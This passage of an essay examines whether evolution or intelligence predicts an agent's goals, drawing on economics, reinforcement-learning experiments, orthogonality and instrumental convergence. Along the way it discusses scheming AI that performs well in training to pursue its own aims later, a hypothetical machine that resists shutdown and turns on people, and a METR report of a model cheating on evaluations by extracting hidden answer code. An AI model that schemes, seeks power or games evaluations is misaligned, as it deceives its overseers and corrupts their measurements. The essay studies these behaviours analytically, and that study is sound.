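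The weight on the extra term depends on how good the individual's own information is. Rayo and Robson describe a hiker crossing Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because he meets so many of them. A strong inherited fear of large animals with fangs and claws does little harm, because there is seldom a good reason to approach one. A similar fear of rivers would do more harm, because there are often good reasons to cross a river, and whether to cross depends on the particular river. If the individual's information became infinitely more precise than the ancestral kind, the extra term would vanish and he would want only offspring.

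The same reasoning applies to learning from others. Monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, but they quickly become afraid after seeing another monkey act frightened near one. They learn to fear flowers this way much less readily. In the model, another animal's behaviour carries information about shared surroundings, and the more precise the ancestral information, the more strongly the individual should respond to that behaviour.

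This argument counts against fitness as the only terminal goal, but not against fitness as one goal among others. Rayo and Robson's utility function includes offspring (y), so taken literally it describes someone who wants offspring and also wants to keep away from lions. But they point out that y depends on the action and the state of the world, so the same function can be rewritten without mentioning offspring. The model therefore does not explain why people seem to lack even a mild wish for fitness, which would lead men to donate to sperm banks. The missing-concept explanation accounts for this better, because our ancestors could not think about either fitness or sperm banks.

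### Tastes that correct mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, drop the assumption of perfect reasoning. They accept that a creature that fully understood the causes and probabilities at work in the world would do best if it wanted only descendants and did not also value eating and sex for their own sake. But nobody has that understanding, and Samuelson and Swinkels think it would be very hard for selection to produce it.

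A small genetic change can make an animal like carrots a little more. If carrots help it reproduce, the change spreads, however complicated the chemistry behind the benefit. Many genetic changes would have to work together for an animal to be born knowing that carrots contain vitamin A, what the vitamin does for the body, and how this affects reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels note that a basic grammar, which people seem to be born with in some form, fits into a couple of dozen pages. A summary of what scientists know about nutrition would take thousands of pages and would probably still be less useful than our sense of taste.

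The model has a single decision. An animal can take an option, such as eating some food at some risk, or leave it. The probability that it survives long enough to reproduce is p if it takes the option and q if it leaves it. The animal estimates both probabilities from unreliable clues, and it must interpret every clue by the same rule, however reliable the clue is. It values survival at 1 and gets a bonus, b, from the act of eating. The animal eats if its estimate of p, plus b, is greater than its estimate of q.

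They prove that the best bonus corrects the animal's mistakes in close decisions. With that bonus, when the animal is undecided, its true chances of surviving are on average equal either way. A bonus of zero, meaning the animal cares only about surviving to reproduce, is best only if the animal's estimates are right in those cases.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal knows it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is random, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best bonus is 1/3. These figures imply that the animal survives to reproduce half the time with no bonus and about 52.5 per cent of the time with the best one. If it knew q, it could reach about 55.6 per cent without any bonus, so the taste for food makes up for nearly half of what the animal loses by not knowing q.

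On this account, how much an animal likes something does not show how much that thing contributes to its fitness. An animal needs no separate desire for a very important activity if it already understands the activity's consequences. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people don't need to desire courtship itself if they like sex and know what leads to it. By contrast, the urge to blink becomes overwhelming within a few seconds, presumably because people almost never have good evidence that holding out would be wise.

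The same want may also need to be stronger in some situations than in others. Suppose an ancestor knows fairly reliably where the herds are, but his belief that food will stay plentiful is unreliable because famines can come after many good years. He would do better to trust his judgement about whether to hunt, but not his judgement that he can pass up a steak already in front of him. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why food is much harder to resist when we can see it. People who put the cashews away before dinner may be coping with a feature that served their ancestors well.

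### Experiments with artificial learners

These models concern choices that people could mostly describe in words. Computer scientists have asked a similar question about simple programs that learn by reinforcement, which try actions and come to favour those that bring more reward. The programmer decides what to reward, and *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives a general definition of the best choice.

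Take a particular learner, a set R of rewards that it could have, a range of environments, and a measure of fitness, F. Give the learner a reward r, put it into an environment drawn at random from the range, and let it learn for a lifetime. The record of that lifetime is its history, h, which has a fitness of F(h). The optimal reward is

r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R.

r* is the reward that leads to the highest expected fitness across these environments when this learner tries to maximize that reward. Since R includes a reward for fitness itself, r* can never do worse than that reward. It may do better, because the learner is limited and its life is short.

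In their first experiment, a learner lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions varied between environments. The learner gained one point of fitness for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty learner could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that did better than the best one based only on fitness penalized thirst. The best size for this penalty was 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. If relief from thirst was too rewarding, the learner drank too often and ate too little.

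Another experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the learner ate it immediately after opening the box. The researchers tried 54,000 rewards. In one version, no food appeared during the first 10,000 steps of the learner's 20,000-step life. The best reward made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than going hungry without opening one. The learner played with the boxes during the first half of its life, when nothing it did could raise its fitness, so it already knew how to open them when the food appeared. A learner rewarded only for fitness had to start learning how to get food at that point.

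A later experiment produced a much larger difference. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm was hidden at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could not see the worm until it reached it, and it planned as if it needed no information beyond what it could currently observe. When rewarded only for eating, the bird tended to get stuck and ate an average of about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently. With this reward, the bird ate about 409 worms.

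The reward for eating failed because it did not suit the bird's poor planning. Singh and colleagues say that a simple reward for fitness could lead to the best behaviour if a learner lived long enough in a stable environment and its learning method was guaranteed to find that behaviour. Even then, the learner might waste much of its life finding it. The results also depend partly on the researchers, who decided which features the rewards could include and chose a reward for novelty because they expected exploration to help. In all these experiments, the best reward still included a reward for eating, which was what counted as fitness. The experiments show how much a limited learner can gain from additional wants, but not that it would do best without wanting fitness.

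Singh and colleagues used a computer search to find good rewards instead of letting them evolve. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a population in which rewards evolved through birth and death alone. Each animal moved around a flat space looking for food. Eating gave it energy, and moving used energy. Animals with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. A newborn inherited two numbers from its parent, a reward for eating and a reward for moving, each slightly altered at random. It inherited nothing its parent had learned.

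The first animals had rewards close to zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food was almost always positive in all five runs, and most values exceeded 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. The reward for movement was slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two, even though all five used the same selection criterion and the same kind of environment. A negative reward makes sense because movement costs energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a positive reward for movement helps newborn animals explore before they have learned where food is, though it may waste energy later.

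The rewards that evolved also depended on the food supply. When food was dense, the reward for food stayed small, apparently because almost any animal could get enough. When the food supply moved periodically from corner to corner, the reward for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. But Kanagawa and Doya did not include a reward for having offspring, so no animal in the simulation could have inherited one. Their results show that selection can produce wants for useful things from almost nothing, but not whether it would favor those wants over a wish for offspring.

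### When selection would favour a wish for fitness

For selection to favour a terminal desire for fitness, a creature would need more than a concept of reproduction. It would have to know most of what its ancestors' successes and failures could have taught it about food, predators and mates, or have such good information of its own that ancestral knowledge would add little. Its mistakes would also have to cancel out in close decisions. A genome has limited room for instructions to build a brain that contains all these facts, so the creature would more likely have to learn them through science. By then, selection would already have given it other desires.

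A mutation would also have to connect wanting to the idea of fitness, and people with this mutation would have to leave more descendants than people with ordinary wants. Rayo and Robson argue that wants like ours could have led hunter-gatherers to the best available choices, in which case selection would not have favoured the mutation. This helps to explain why our wants did not change when people began to understand reproduction. They could use that understanding to serve the wants they already had.

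Wanting fitness is most advantageous when the world changes in ways that a creature understands but its other desires are not adapted to. Contraception and sperm banks are examples. A man who wanted fitness could start donating to sperm banks immediately, whereas selection would need many generations to produce men who enjoyed donating.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, imagines human technology freezing at its present level while selection continues for a vastly longer time. Some of the resulting people might value inclusive fitness for its own sake. Others might value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, without aiming at fitness even as a means. Still others might have different long-term goals and pursue fitness to gain the power to achieve them. Carlsmith offers this as a loose analogy for AI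 training, in which the people seeking power correspond to systems that perform well in training so that they can pursue their own aims later.

The economists' models give some reason to expect people who value something close to fitness. Once technology is frozen, contraceptives and sperm banks become as permanent a part of the environment as sweet fruit once was, so selection has time to shape people's feelings about them. Disgust at contraceptives or pleasure in donating sperm could develop through small changes to existing feelings. As these feelings became better suited to the frozen world, deliberately pursuing fitness would give a person less and less advantage.

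A lineage of people who pursued fitness for the sake of some other goal might not last. Suppose a woman has ten children so that her religion will prevail in a thousand years. Her genes spread as long as her children have large families too. But if they inherit only her capacity for devotion, and devote themselves to chess, the large families end. They continue only if each generation acquires her goal, through inheritance or upbringing, whereas a love of babies leads people to have children whatever else they believe.

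The first group might still win. Its members would understand reproduction as well as biologists do today, so the missing-concept explanation would no longer apply to them. They might also adapt faster than their neighbours before selection had adjusted anyone's feelings to the new conditions.

Carlsmith warns that the analogy has many confounding factors. Selection acts on genomes, which build brains that then learn values, and culture also affects who has children. Humans also have no clear counterpart to an AI's future chance to escape or take over. He adds that it would be better still to imagine evolution selecting on brains from the beginning, since human values might then have been quite different by the time people understood evolution. In that version, a taste for sugar would not have had millions of years to become established before anyone could form the idea of having descendants.

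## What intelligence by itself says about goals

We can explain why human beings like sugar and fear lions if we know their history. People who make the capability inference claim to learn about an agent's goals from its intelligence alone, without knowing its history.

The argument is that a highly intelligent agent probably has a certain goal, G, because minds with G are much more likely to be highly intelligent than minds with other goals, and G was not very improbable to begin with. The employer who expected a brilliant applicant to head the company one day never stated the claim about G, but his conclusion depends on it.

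For most goals, it is hard to defend the claim that minds with that goal are more likely to be intelligent than minds with other goals. A good memory, a talent for planning and knowledge of chemistry are about as useful to someone who wants to cure malaria as to someone who wants to poison a city. If intelligence helps with almost any goal, minds with different goals should be about equally likely to be intelligent.

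Suppose an observer knows that a mind wants either descendants, knowledge or beautiful shells, and thinks the three equally likely. She estimates that the probability of reaching human-level intelligence is 0.010 for a mind that wants descendants, 0.011 for one that wants knowledge and 0.009 for one that wants shells. She then learns that this mind has reached human-level intelligence. The three figures add up to 0.030, so the probability that it wants descendants is 0.010 divided by 0.030, or about 33 per cent, as before. The probability that it wants knowledge rises to about 37 per cent, and the probability that it wants shells falls to 30 per cent.

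All three figures are small, but only their ratios matter. The largest is 0.011 divided by 0.009, or about 1.2. For the observer to be 90 per cent sure from intelligence alone that the mind wants knowledge, minds with that goal would have to be eighteen times as likely to reach human level as minds with either of the other two goals.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the idea that intelligence can serve almost any goal in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle be paired with "more or less any final goal" (his term for a terminal goal). The name compares intelligence and final goals to the two perpendicular axes of a graph, on which each point is a possible agent. One of Bostrom's examples is a very intelligent machine that wants only to count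 the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

By intelligence he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a clever mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay clever for long. He also points out that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a machine a particular goal could still be very difficult in practice.

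The thesis rules out certainty, but the capability inference concerns only what is probable, so the thesis does not refute it. A person of any height can play basketball or the violin, but someone guessing which of the two a very tall stranger plays should still guess basketball. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis in this cautious way, as meaning that a system's great capability does not guarantee any particular final goal, whether that is human welfare, the moral good or an aversion to power.

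The thesis leads to nearly equal probabilities only with the added premise that different goals require much the same abilities. This is true of many ambitious goals but not of very easy ones. The larva of the sea squirt, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A creature that wants only to stay on a rock gains little from intelligence, so high intelligence is some evidence that a creature wants something harder to get.

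### Moral insight and self-defeating goals

Some philosophers think intelligence strongly favours one goal. If there are moral facts, a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover them as it discovers the facts of chemistry. If nobody can fully understand these facts without being moved by them, very intelligent minds will come to want what is good.

Bostrom's first defence comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom adds defences that do not depend on it. An intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs lead it to want, or it might never form those beliefs. He also suggests that a system could plan extremely well without anything like beliefs and desires. This is less convincing, because a system that plans for an outcome seems to have something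 that functions as a desire.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Even if Parfit was right, the man could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, because he could be excellent at arranging for all his dental work to fall on Tuesdays.

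This defence shows that an intelligent mind could lack moral insight, but not that many would. A critic can reply that people use the same ability to weigh reasons in ethics as in physics or law, so minds that reason well about physics or law but lack moral insight would be rare. Suppose an observer thinks there is a one in five chance that high intelligence always leads to wanting the good. If it doesn't, she expects one intelligent mind in a hundred to want the good. She should then put the probability that a given intelligent mind wants the good at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21 per cent. Anyone who takes the objection seriously therefore has to accept that a mind's intelligence may be considerable evidence about whether it wants the good, though the argument gives no reason to think it wants fitness.

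*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the thesis. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and that stories about a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values completely. Bostrom would accept part of this, since he says it would not be surprising if an intelligent alien that had evolved cared about food, injury or its offspring. But anyone who predicts these motives is making a selection inference, because the prediction relies on the alien having evolved, and its intelligence alone would not be enough to support it.

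Another objection comes from tests of AI. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to study and improve robot behaviour, claims that its data appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis. It argues that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense, which makes the paperclip story unlikely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related point about a standard example of a badly learned goal, in which an agent collects keys and ignores the chests they open. It observes that any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake.

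Such understanding makes a capable system less likely to do harm by misunderstanding its instructions. It does much less to show that the system wants what the instructions were meant to achieve. A good swindler, for example, needs to know what his victims would consider fair in order to cheat them.

Goals that work against intelligence itself are an exception to the thesis. Suppose the observer adds a fourth goal to her list, to be as stupid as possible, and estimates that minds with this goal reach human-level intelligence with probability 0.0001. If all four goals were equally likely at first, learning that the mind is intelligent lowers the probability of this one from 25 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The other three end up with almost the same probabilities as they did when they were the only goals on the list. Intelligence can be strong evidence against a few goals while leaving the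 rest nearly as uncertain as before.

A goal might also disappear because the agent gives it up, though Bostrom thinks agents usually have a reason not to. A collector who stops wanting shells will end up with fewer of them, so as long as he wants shells, he has a reason to keep wanting them. But agents sometimes have a reason to change their goals. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it, provided they can check that it has really done so. People sometimes decide to have a child they do not yet care about because they expect to love the child for its own sake later. If intelligent agents could inspect one another's goals, pressures like these might make their goals somewhat more alike. That would depend on what their neighbours rewarded as well as on how intelligent they were.

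### What human variety adds

Theodore Kaczynski was an able mathematician who left his university post and later spent seventeen years sending bombs, mostly to strangers. Other mathematicians of similar ability spent those years proving theorems, raising families or making money. Such differences are direct evidence that human-level intelligence is compatible with many goals, and some evidence against the claim that intelligence reliably brings moral insight.

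Some differences in people's goals are only apparent. Two voters who disagree about taxes may both want their country to be prosperous but differ about how to achieve it. Still, it is hard to explain every difference this way. A monk and a gambler could agree on all the facts about monasteries and casinos and want different lives.

Human minds also cover only a small part of the range of possible minds. Bostrom compares Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, with Benny Hill, the television comedian. Their brains were nearly identical in structure, and their minds were very similar by the standard of all possible minds. Their personalities seem very different to us because we judge by the range of people we know. If minds this similar can differ so much in what they want, minds with other structures could presumably differ more.

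But most people also want many of the same things, including company, comfort and the safety of their own children. An observer who looked only at humans could not tell whether these wants came from intelligence or from shared ancestry, because everyone has both. Ancestry is the better explanation, because other mammals such as rats and dogs also seek company and comfort and protect their young, even though they are much less intelligent than we are.

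### Survival, resources and other useful things

Intelligence does support predictions about instrumental goals. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and resources. For example, a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi can calculate more of them if it has more computers, and none once it is switched off. The more intelligent the machine is, the more likely it is to recognize that staying on and getting more computers would help it achieve its goal.

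The prediction depends on circumstances. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more knowledge of its own, and one that arrives late may find that others already hold all the resources. But even an agent with a modest goal can want unlimited resources if it gives up nothing to get them. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using spare resources to recount them, since each count makes it slightly more certain that there are 32.

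These goals do not reveal the terminal goal behind them, because so many terminal goals would produce them. Bostrom notes that nobody would say people have a "drive" to fill out tax returns, although most people do it to avoid trouble. A tax inspector learns almost nothing about what people want from life by reading their returns. Similarly, suppose that a machine that wants decimals of pi would try to acquire computers with probability 0.95, and a machine that wants human welfare would do so with probability 0.93. Seeing a machine acquire computers then favours the pi goal over the welfare goal by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02.

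Humans pose a further difficulty because we also seem to want some of these things for their own sake. A novelist may want to live long enough to finish her book, but she would still be afraid of drowning the day after she finished it. We cannot tell from her efforts to stay alive how much of her wish to live depends on the book.

Helpful behaviour can be just as uninformative about a system's goals. Bostrom points out that the pi machine might serve people faithfully while this was the best way to get more decimals, then turn on them once it expected to get more by destroying them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* questions the argument that advanced AI will pursue catastrophic goals, but also notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have little reason to announce its plans.

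*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes only that if agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power, we should not be extremely confident in advance that a particular agent won't. A stronger conclusion would need some account of which goals real agents are likely to have, because most possible goals could lead to power-seeking even if the few that people build into machines do not.

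### Measuring capability without knowing the goal

The capability inference begins with the observation that an agent is intelligent, but that observation already involves an assumption about goals. If intelligence is the ability to bring about outcomes, a person has to decide which outcomes count as successes before measuring it. A father who loses at chess to his six-year-old daughter may be a poor player, or a good one who is skilled at losing on purpose without her noticing.

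*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general the problem is. It describes an agent by a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all of the agent's skill and biases. The agent's policy, π, is what it does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if p(R) = π.

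For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

Suppose a woman always takes soup in the canteen on cold days and salad on warm days. At least three accounts explain what she does on a cold day:

| Planner | Reward for soup | Reward for salad | Choice |
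|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Soup |
| Anti-greedy: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Soup |
| Indifferent: takes soup on cold days whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Soup |

For warm days, the rewards for soup and salad swap, and the indifferent planner takes salad. The woman gets the lunch she wants every day on the greedy account, gets the wrong lunch every day on the anti-greedy account, and does not care what she eats on the indifferent account. Watching her for another year would not help, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every situation.

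When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. Accounts like the three in the table require little more than a description of the behaviour, so their programs are among the shortest that fit. A realistic account of a person's desires and biases requires a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a short extra instruction, so a realistic account is about as simple as one in which the person wants exactly the opposite. These results are partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one.

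In ordinary life, people get around the problem by making assumptions about how others choose. For example, they assume that an adult who picks the same lunch for years probably likes it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. They add that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

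The same lunch can therefore be evidence of perfect competence or perfect incompetence. This ambiguity matters less with harder tasks, because both explanations require skill. A man who steers a boat safely through a reef would have to keep track of the rocks even if he were trying to wreck it and did everything backwards. So an observer can often be fairly sure that an agent is very skilled without being sure what it is trying to do.

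The problem also affects the measurement of real AI systems. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was using software tasks to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

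METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave about 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

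A stolen answer is a failure if the goal is to solve each task within its rules, but a success, and perhaps an ingenious one, if the goal is a high score by any means. The 11.3-hour figure may also understate what the model could do within the rules, since it might have been able to solve tasks on which it cheated. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

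### Intelligence and number of children

Intelligence tests for people depend on a similar assumption, that test takers are trying to do well. Given that assumption, researchers can check whether more intelligent people come closer to maximizing their number of offspring. Most people do not pursue fitness for its own sake, but perhaps the most intelligent come closer to doing so.

Sweden has unusually good data because, for much of the twentieth century, the law required young men to take cognitive tests before military service. *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (Kolk and Barclay, 2019) linked the results to birth records for a population of 779,146 men, nearly all followed to at least age 50. The men averaged 1.80 children. Those in the lowest of nine score groups averaged 1.41, and those in the groups above the median averaged between 1.87 and 1.89.

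Kolk and Barclay also compared full brothers, who share much of their upbringing. In this comparison, men in the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children than men with median scores, and men in the highest had 0.09 more. The main difference was in childlessness, which was about twice as common in the lowest group as at the median. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, found a similar pattern among Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. The lowest scorers were the most likely to have no children, but those who already had several were more likely than other fathers to have another.

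An earlier review, *A systematic review of the state of literature* (Reeve, Heeney and Woodley of Menie, 2018), found a negative relationship instead. Across 17 datasets, 12 of them from the United States, the average correlation between test scores and number of children was −0.11. That accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in family size. The correlation was stronger for women (−0.13) than for men (−0.06). A correlation between scores and family size cannot establish a genetic decline in intelligence, though Reeve and colleagues present their result as part of one.

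The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In Sweden, men in the top-scoring group became fathers at 31 on average, compared with 27.6 in the bottom group. Before the age of 30, low-scoring men had about twice as many children as the highest scorers, so counting children too early gives the wrong answer. When Reeve and colleagues looked only at samples of men with an average age of at least 45, the correlation shrank to −0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Kolk and Barclay add that surveys and school samples often miss people with very low scores, who account for most of the difference in Sweden. However, the conscription records contain no women, and the negative correlation among women in the review was much less sensitive to age.

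Neither set of results shows that intelligence itself changes how many children people have. Men with very low scores are more likely to be ill or disabled, to earn little and to have trouble finding a partner. Comparing brothers removes the influence of a shared home but not of an illness that only one of them has. Personality matters too. In *The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes*, which also uses Swedish records, men with the lowest score on one personality rating had 0.20 fewer children than men with a middling score, even after allowing for cognitive ability. Allowing for income and education as well reduced the gap to 0.09.

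Even if intelligence itself caused differences in family size, we could infer little about motives from that. Intelligence helps people get what they want, and many people want children, so intelligent men could have larger families without caring about fitness. Intelligent women could have smaller families because they are better at avoiding unwanted births. Reeve and colleagues cite a study by Satoshi Kanazawa that asked people directly whether they wanted children. At 23, more intelligent people of both sexes were more likely to say they wanted to remain childless. By 47, the more intelligent women were more likely to have remained childless, but the more intelligent men were not. We therefore could not have inferred what those men wanted at 23 from family size alone.

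The most informative feature of the Swedish figures may be that the number of children men have hardly changes with intelligence above the median. Kolk and Barclay suggest that successful men are better able to afford the two or three children that most people would like. If the men had wanted as many children as possible, we would expect the highest scorers to find ways to have more than men of slightly above average ability, but both groups had slightly fewer than two.

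## What an outside observer could have predicted about human goals

An observer who knew only that humans are intelligent could infer little about what we want for its own sake, but could infer more by also knowing our history. One such observer would be an alien biologist who had studied where our ancestors lived, how their bodies worked and how selection acted on them, but had never met a modern human.

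The observer could apply the selection inference directly and predict that people want fitness. Or she could ask which desires would have led our ancestors to reproduce, and predict that people have those. The table lists the predictions she could reasonably have made.

| Area | Evidence available | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Bodies need energy and salt; sugar and fat are scarce | People like sweet, fatty and salty food | Right, though people also enjoy chilli and calorie-free sweeteners |
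| Sex | Reproduction requires mating | People strongly desire sex | Right, though many use contraception |
| Care of kin | Infants are helpless for years | Parents are devoted to their own children | Mostly right, though people also adopt strangers' babies and dote on pets |
| Status | Rank in a small group affects access to food, mates and allies | People want rank and respect | Right, though some seek it in chess and others renounce it |
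| Curiosity | Surroundings vary and childhood is long | People explore things that may prove useful | Right, though they also study distant galaxies |
| Art | Display may attract mates or allies | People may show off their skill somehow | Partly right, though many people sing or draw with no audience |
| Fitness itself | Selection favoured whatever raised fitness, but no early ancestor had the concept | From the criterion alone: people want fitness. From the missing concept: they do not | The prediction from the criterion alone is wrong |

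Anyone who fills in such a table today already knows the last column, so the predictions deserve some suspicion. One check is whether the biologist could have explained the opposite outcome just as easily. If people made no art, she could say that singing wastes energy and attracts predators, so she earns little credit for predicting some kind of display. She would find it much harder to explain an ape with no interest in mating.

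The biologist predicts human goals well in most areas as long as she treats selection as a clue to which desires were useful. She goes wrong when she assumes that the selection criterion itself is the goal. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope attributes this failure to our ancestors' lack of a concept of fitness. The biologist knew they lacked this concept, so she could have avoided the mistake.

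### How much detail a prediction can bear

A biologist observing from outside could safely have predicted that people would look after children. A prediction that they would look after their own children and ignore everyone else's would have been less accurate, because some people adopt. The biologist would probably not have thought to predict that some people would spend a month's wages on surgery for an elderly cat.

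Suppose people could make 100,000 different foods, and the biologist uses her knowledge of nutrition to narrow their favourite down to 1,000. If she has no reason to choose one of those over another, her chance of naming the favourite has risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. She will still almost certainly name the wrong food, although she has learned a great deal about human taste.

A general prediction can also fail because it identifies the wrong goal. "People want calories" and "people want sweetness" are about equally general, and in ancestral conditions they would have predicted many of the same choices. They lead to different predictions about sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, lists sucralose among the likings that Yudkowsky and Soares consider very hard to predict, along with ice cream,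 sex with contraception and the peacock's liking for giant colourful tails. The biologist could have predicted the liking for sucralose more easily if she had known that people can taste sweetness but not calories. She would have had to learn this from facts about tongues and brains rather than from more facts about fitness.

### Ice cream and bear fat

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use food to argue that we can know a great deal about what shaped a mind and still not know what it will want. They imagine aliens who understand that our taste buds evolved to reward fat and sugar, and who may even work out that we crave salt. The aliens therefore expect us to love something like bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, and do not expect ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, similarly, even if we understood an AI's training this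 well, we would not know what it would do if it could control the future.

Yudkowsky had earlier made the stronger claim that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. A reader showed that this was false. Honey is about 82 per cent sugar, so a mixture of equal parts honey and pure animal fat is 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat. Ice cream is typically about 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat, and it has less salt than animal fat. Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought it made the analogy more meaningful. An alien who assumed that people would like whatever had the most sugar, salt and fat would be wrong, since people choose a food with less of all three and want it frozen.

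Liu (2025) noticed in *I Ate Bear Fat to Prove a Point* that the argument assumes people would not enjoy the aliens' dish. Liu served rendered bear fat with honey, flaky salt, bread and crackers at a gathering of bloggers. Liu gave it 6 or 7 out of 10 and went back for more. About ten people tried it, and six of them rated both the snack and ice cream out of ten. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one gave both full marks. Both averaged 8.5.

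Six people who volunteer to eat bear fat are not a fair sample of humanity. Liu also points out that they may have enjoyed the novelty, and that they compared a carefully prepared snack in front of them with their memory of ice cream. Still, the result somewhat weakens the example, which relies partly on the assumption that the dish is revolting. The aliens' general description of human taste seems good enough to identify an unfamiliar food that some people enjoy.

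It is harder to say what people would choose if they could have anything. Yudkowsky replied that bear fat with honey is not a popular treat in supermarkets. Several readers answered that nobody can farm bears like cows, so its absence from the shops is weak evidence about its taste. One added that if only cost keeps people from eating bear fat, they would switch to it once they became rich and powerful enough, and that an agent with that much freedom is exactly the kind whose choices are supposed to be unpredictable.

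This would be a good reply if people preferred bear fat to everything else they could make, but a tie with ice cream among six adventurous eaters doesn't show that. Beef fat is cheap, and anyone can mix it with honey and salt, yet few people do. One reader who cooks with it said that it is waxy at room temperature and may feel wrong in the mouth. So texture matters as well as nutrients, and the aliens didn't mention texture.

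Another reader thought the aliens had not tried hard enough. Large amounts of pure fat make people feel sick, whereas the fat in cream is already dispersed in water and easier to digest. Raw meat from wild animals carries parasites. People who want to produce food in bulk will keep docile animals that eat grass. An alien who thought about all this might predict sweetened cream instead of bear fat, though perhaps not that people would freeze it.

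But that reader had eaten ice cream before explaining it. To reach the same answer in advance, the alien would need to know about digestion, parasites and farming, and to realise that these facts mattered out of thousands of others. To test this kind of reasoning fairly, someone could pick an animal they knew nothing about, read about its surroundings and write down a prediction of what it likes before looking up the answer.

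### A maker's purpose and a creature's goals

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *On Fleshling Safety* (October 2025), a long fictional dialogue between two robots that he says is best read as nonfiction. One of the robots, Trapaucius, seeded Earth with a simple self-copying chemical billions of years ago. On a later visit he found creatures making bows and arrows, whom he calls fleshlings. He wants their precious metals and expects them to adopt whatever goals he gives them once he reveals himself as their creator, but his friend Klurl is worried.

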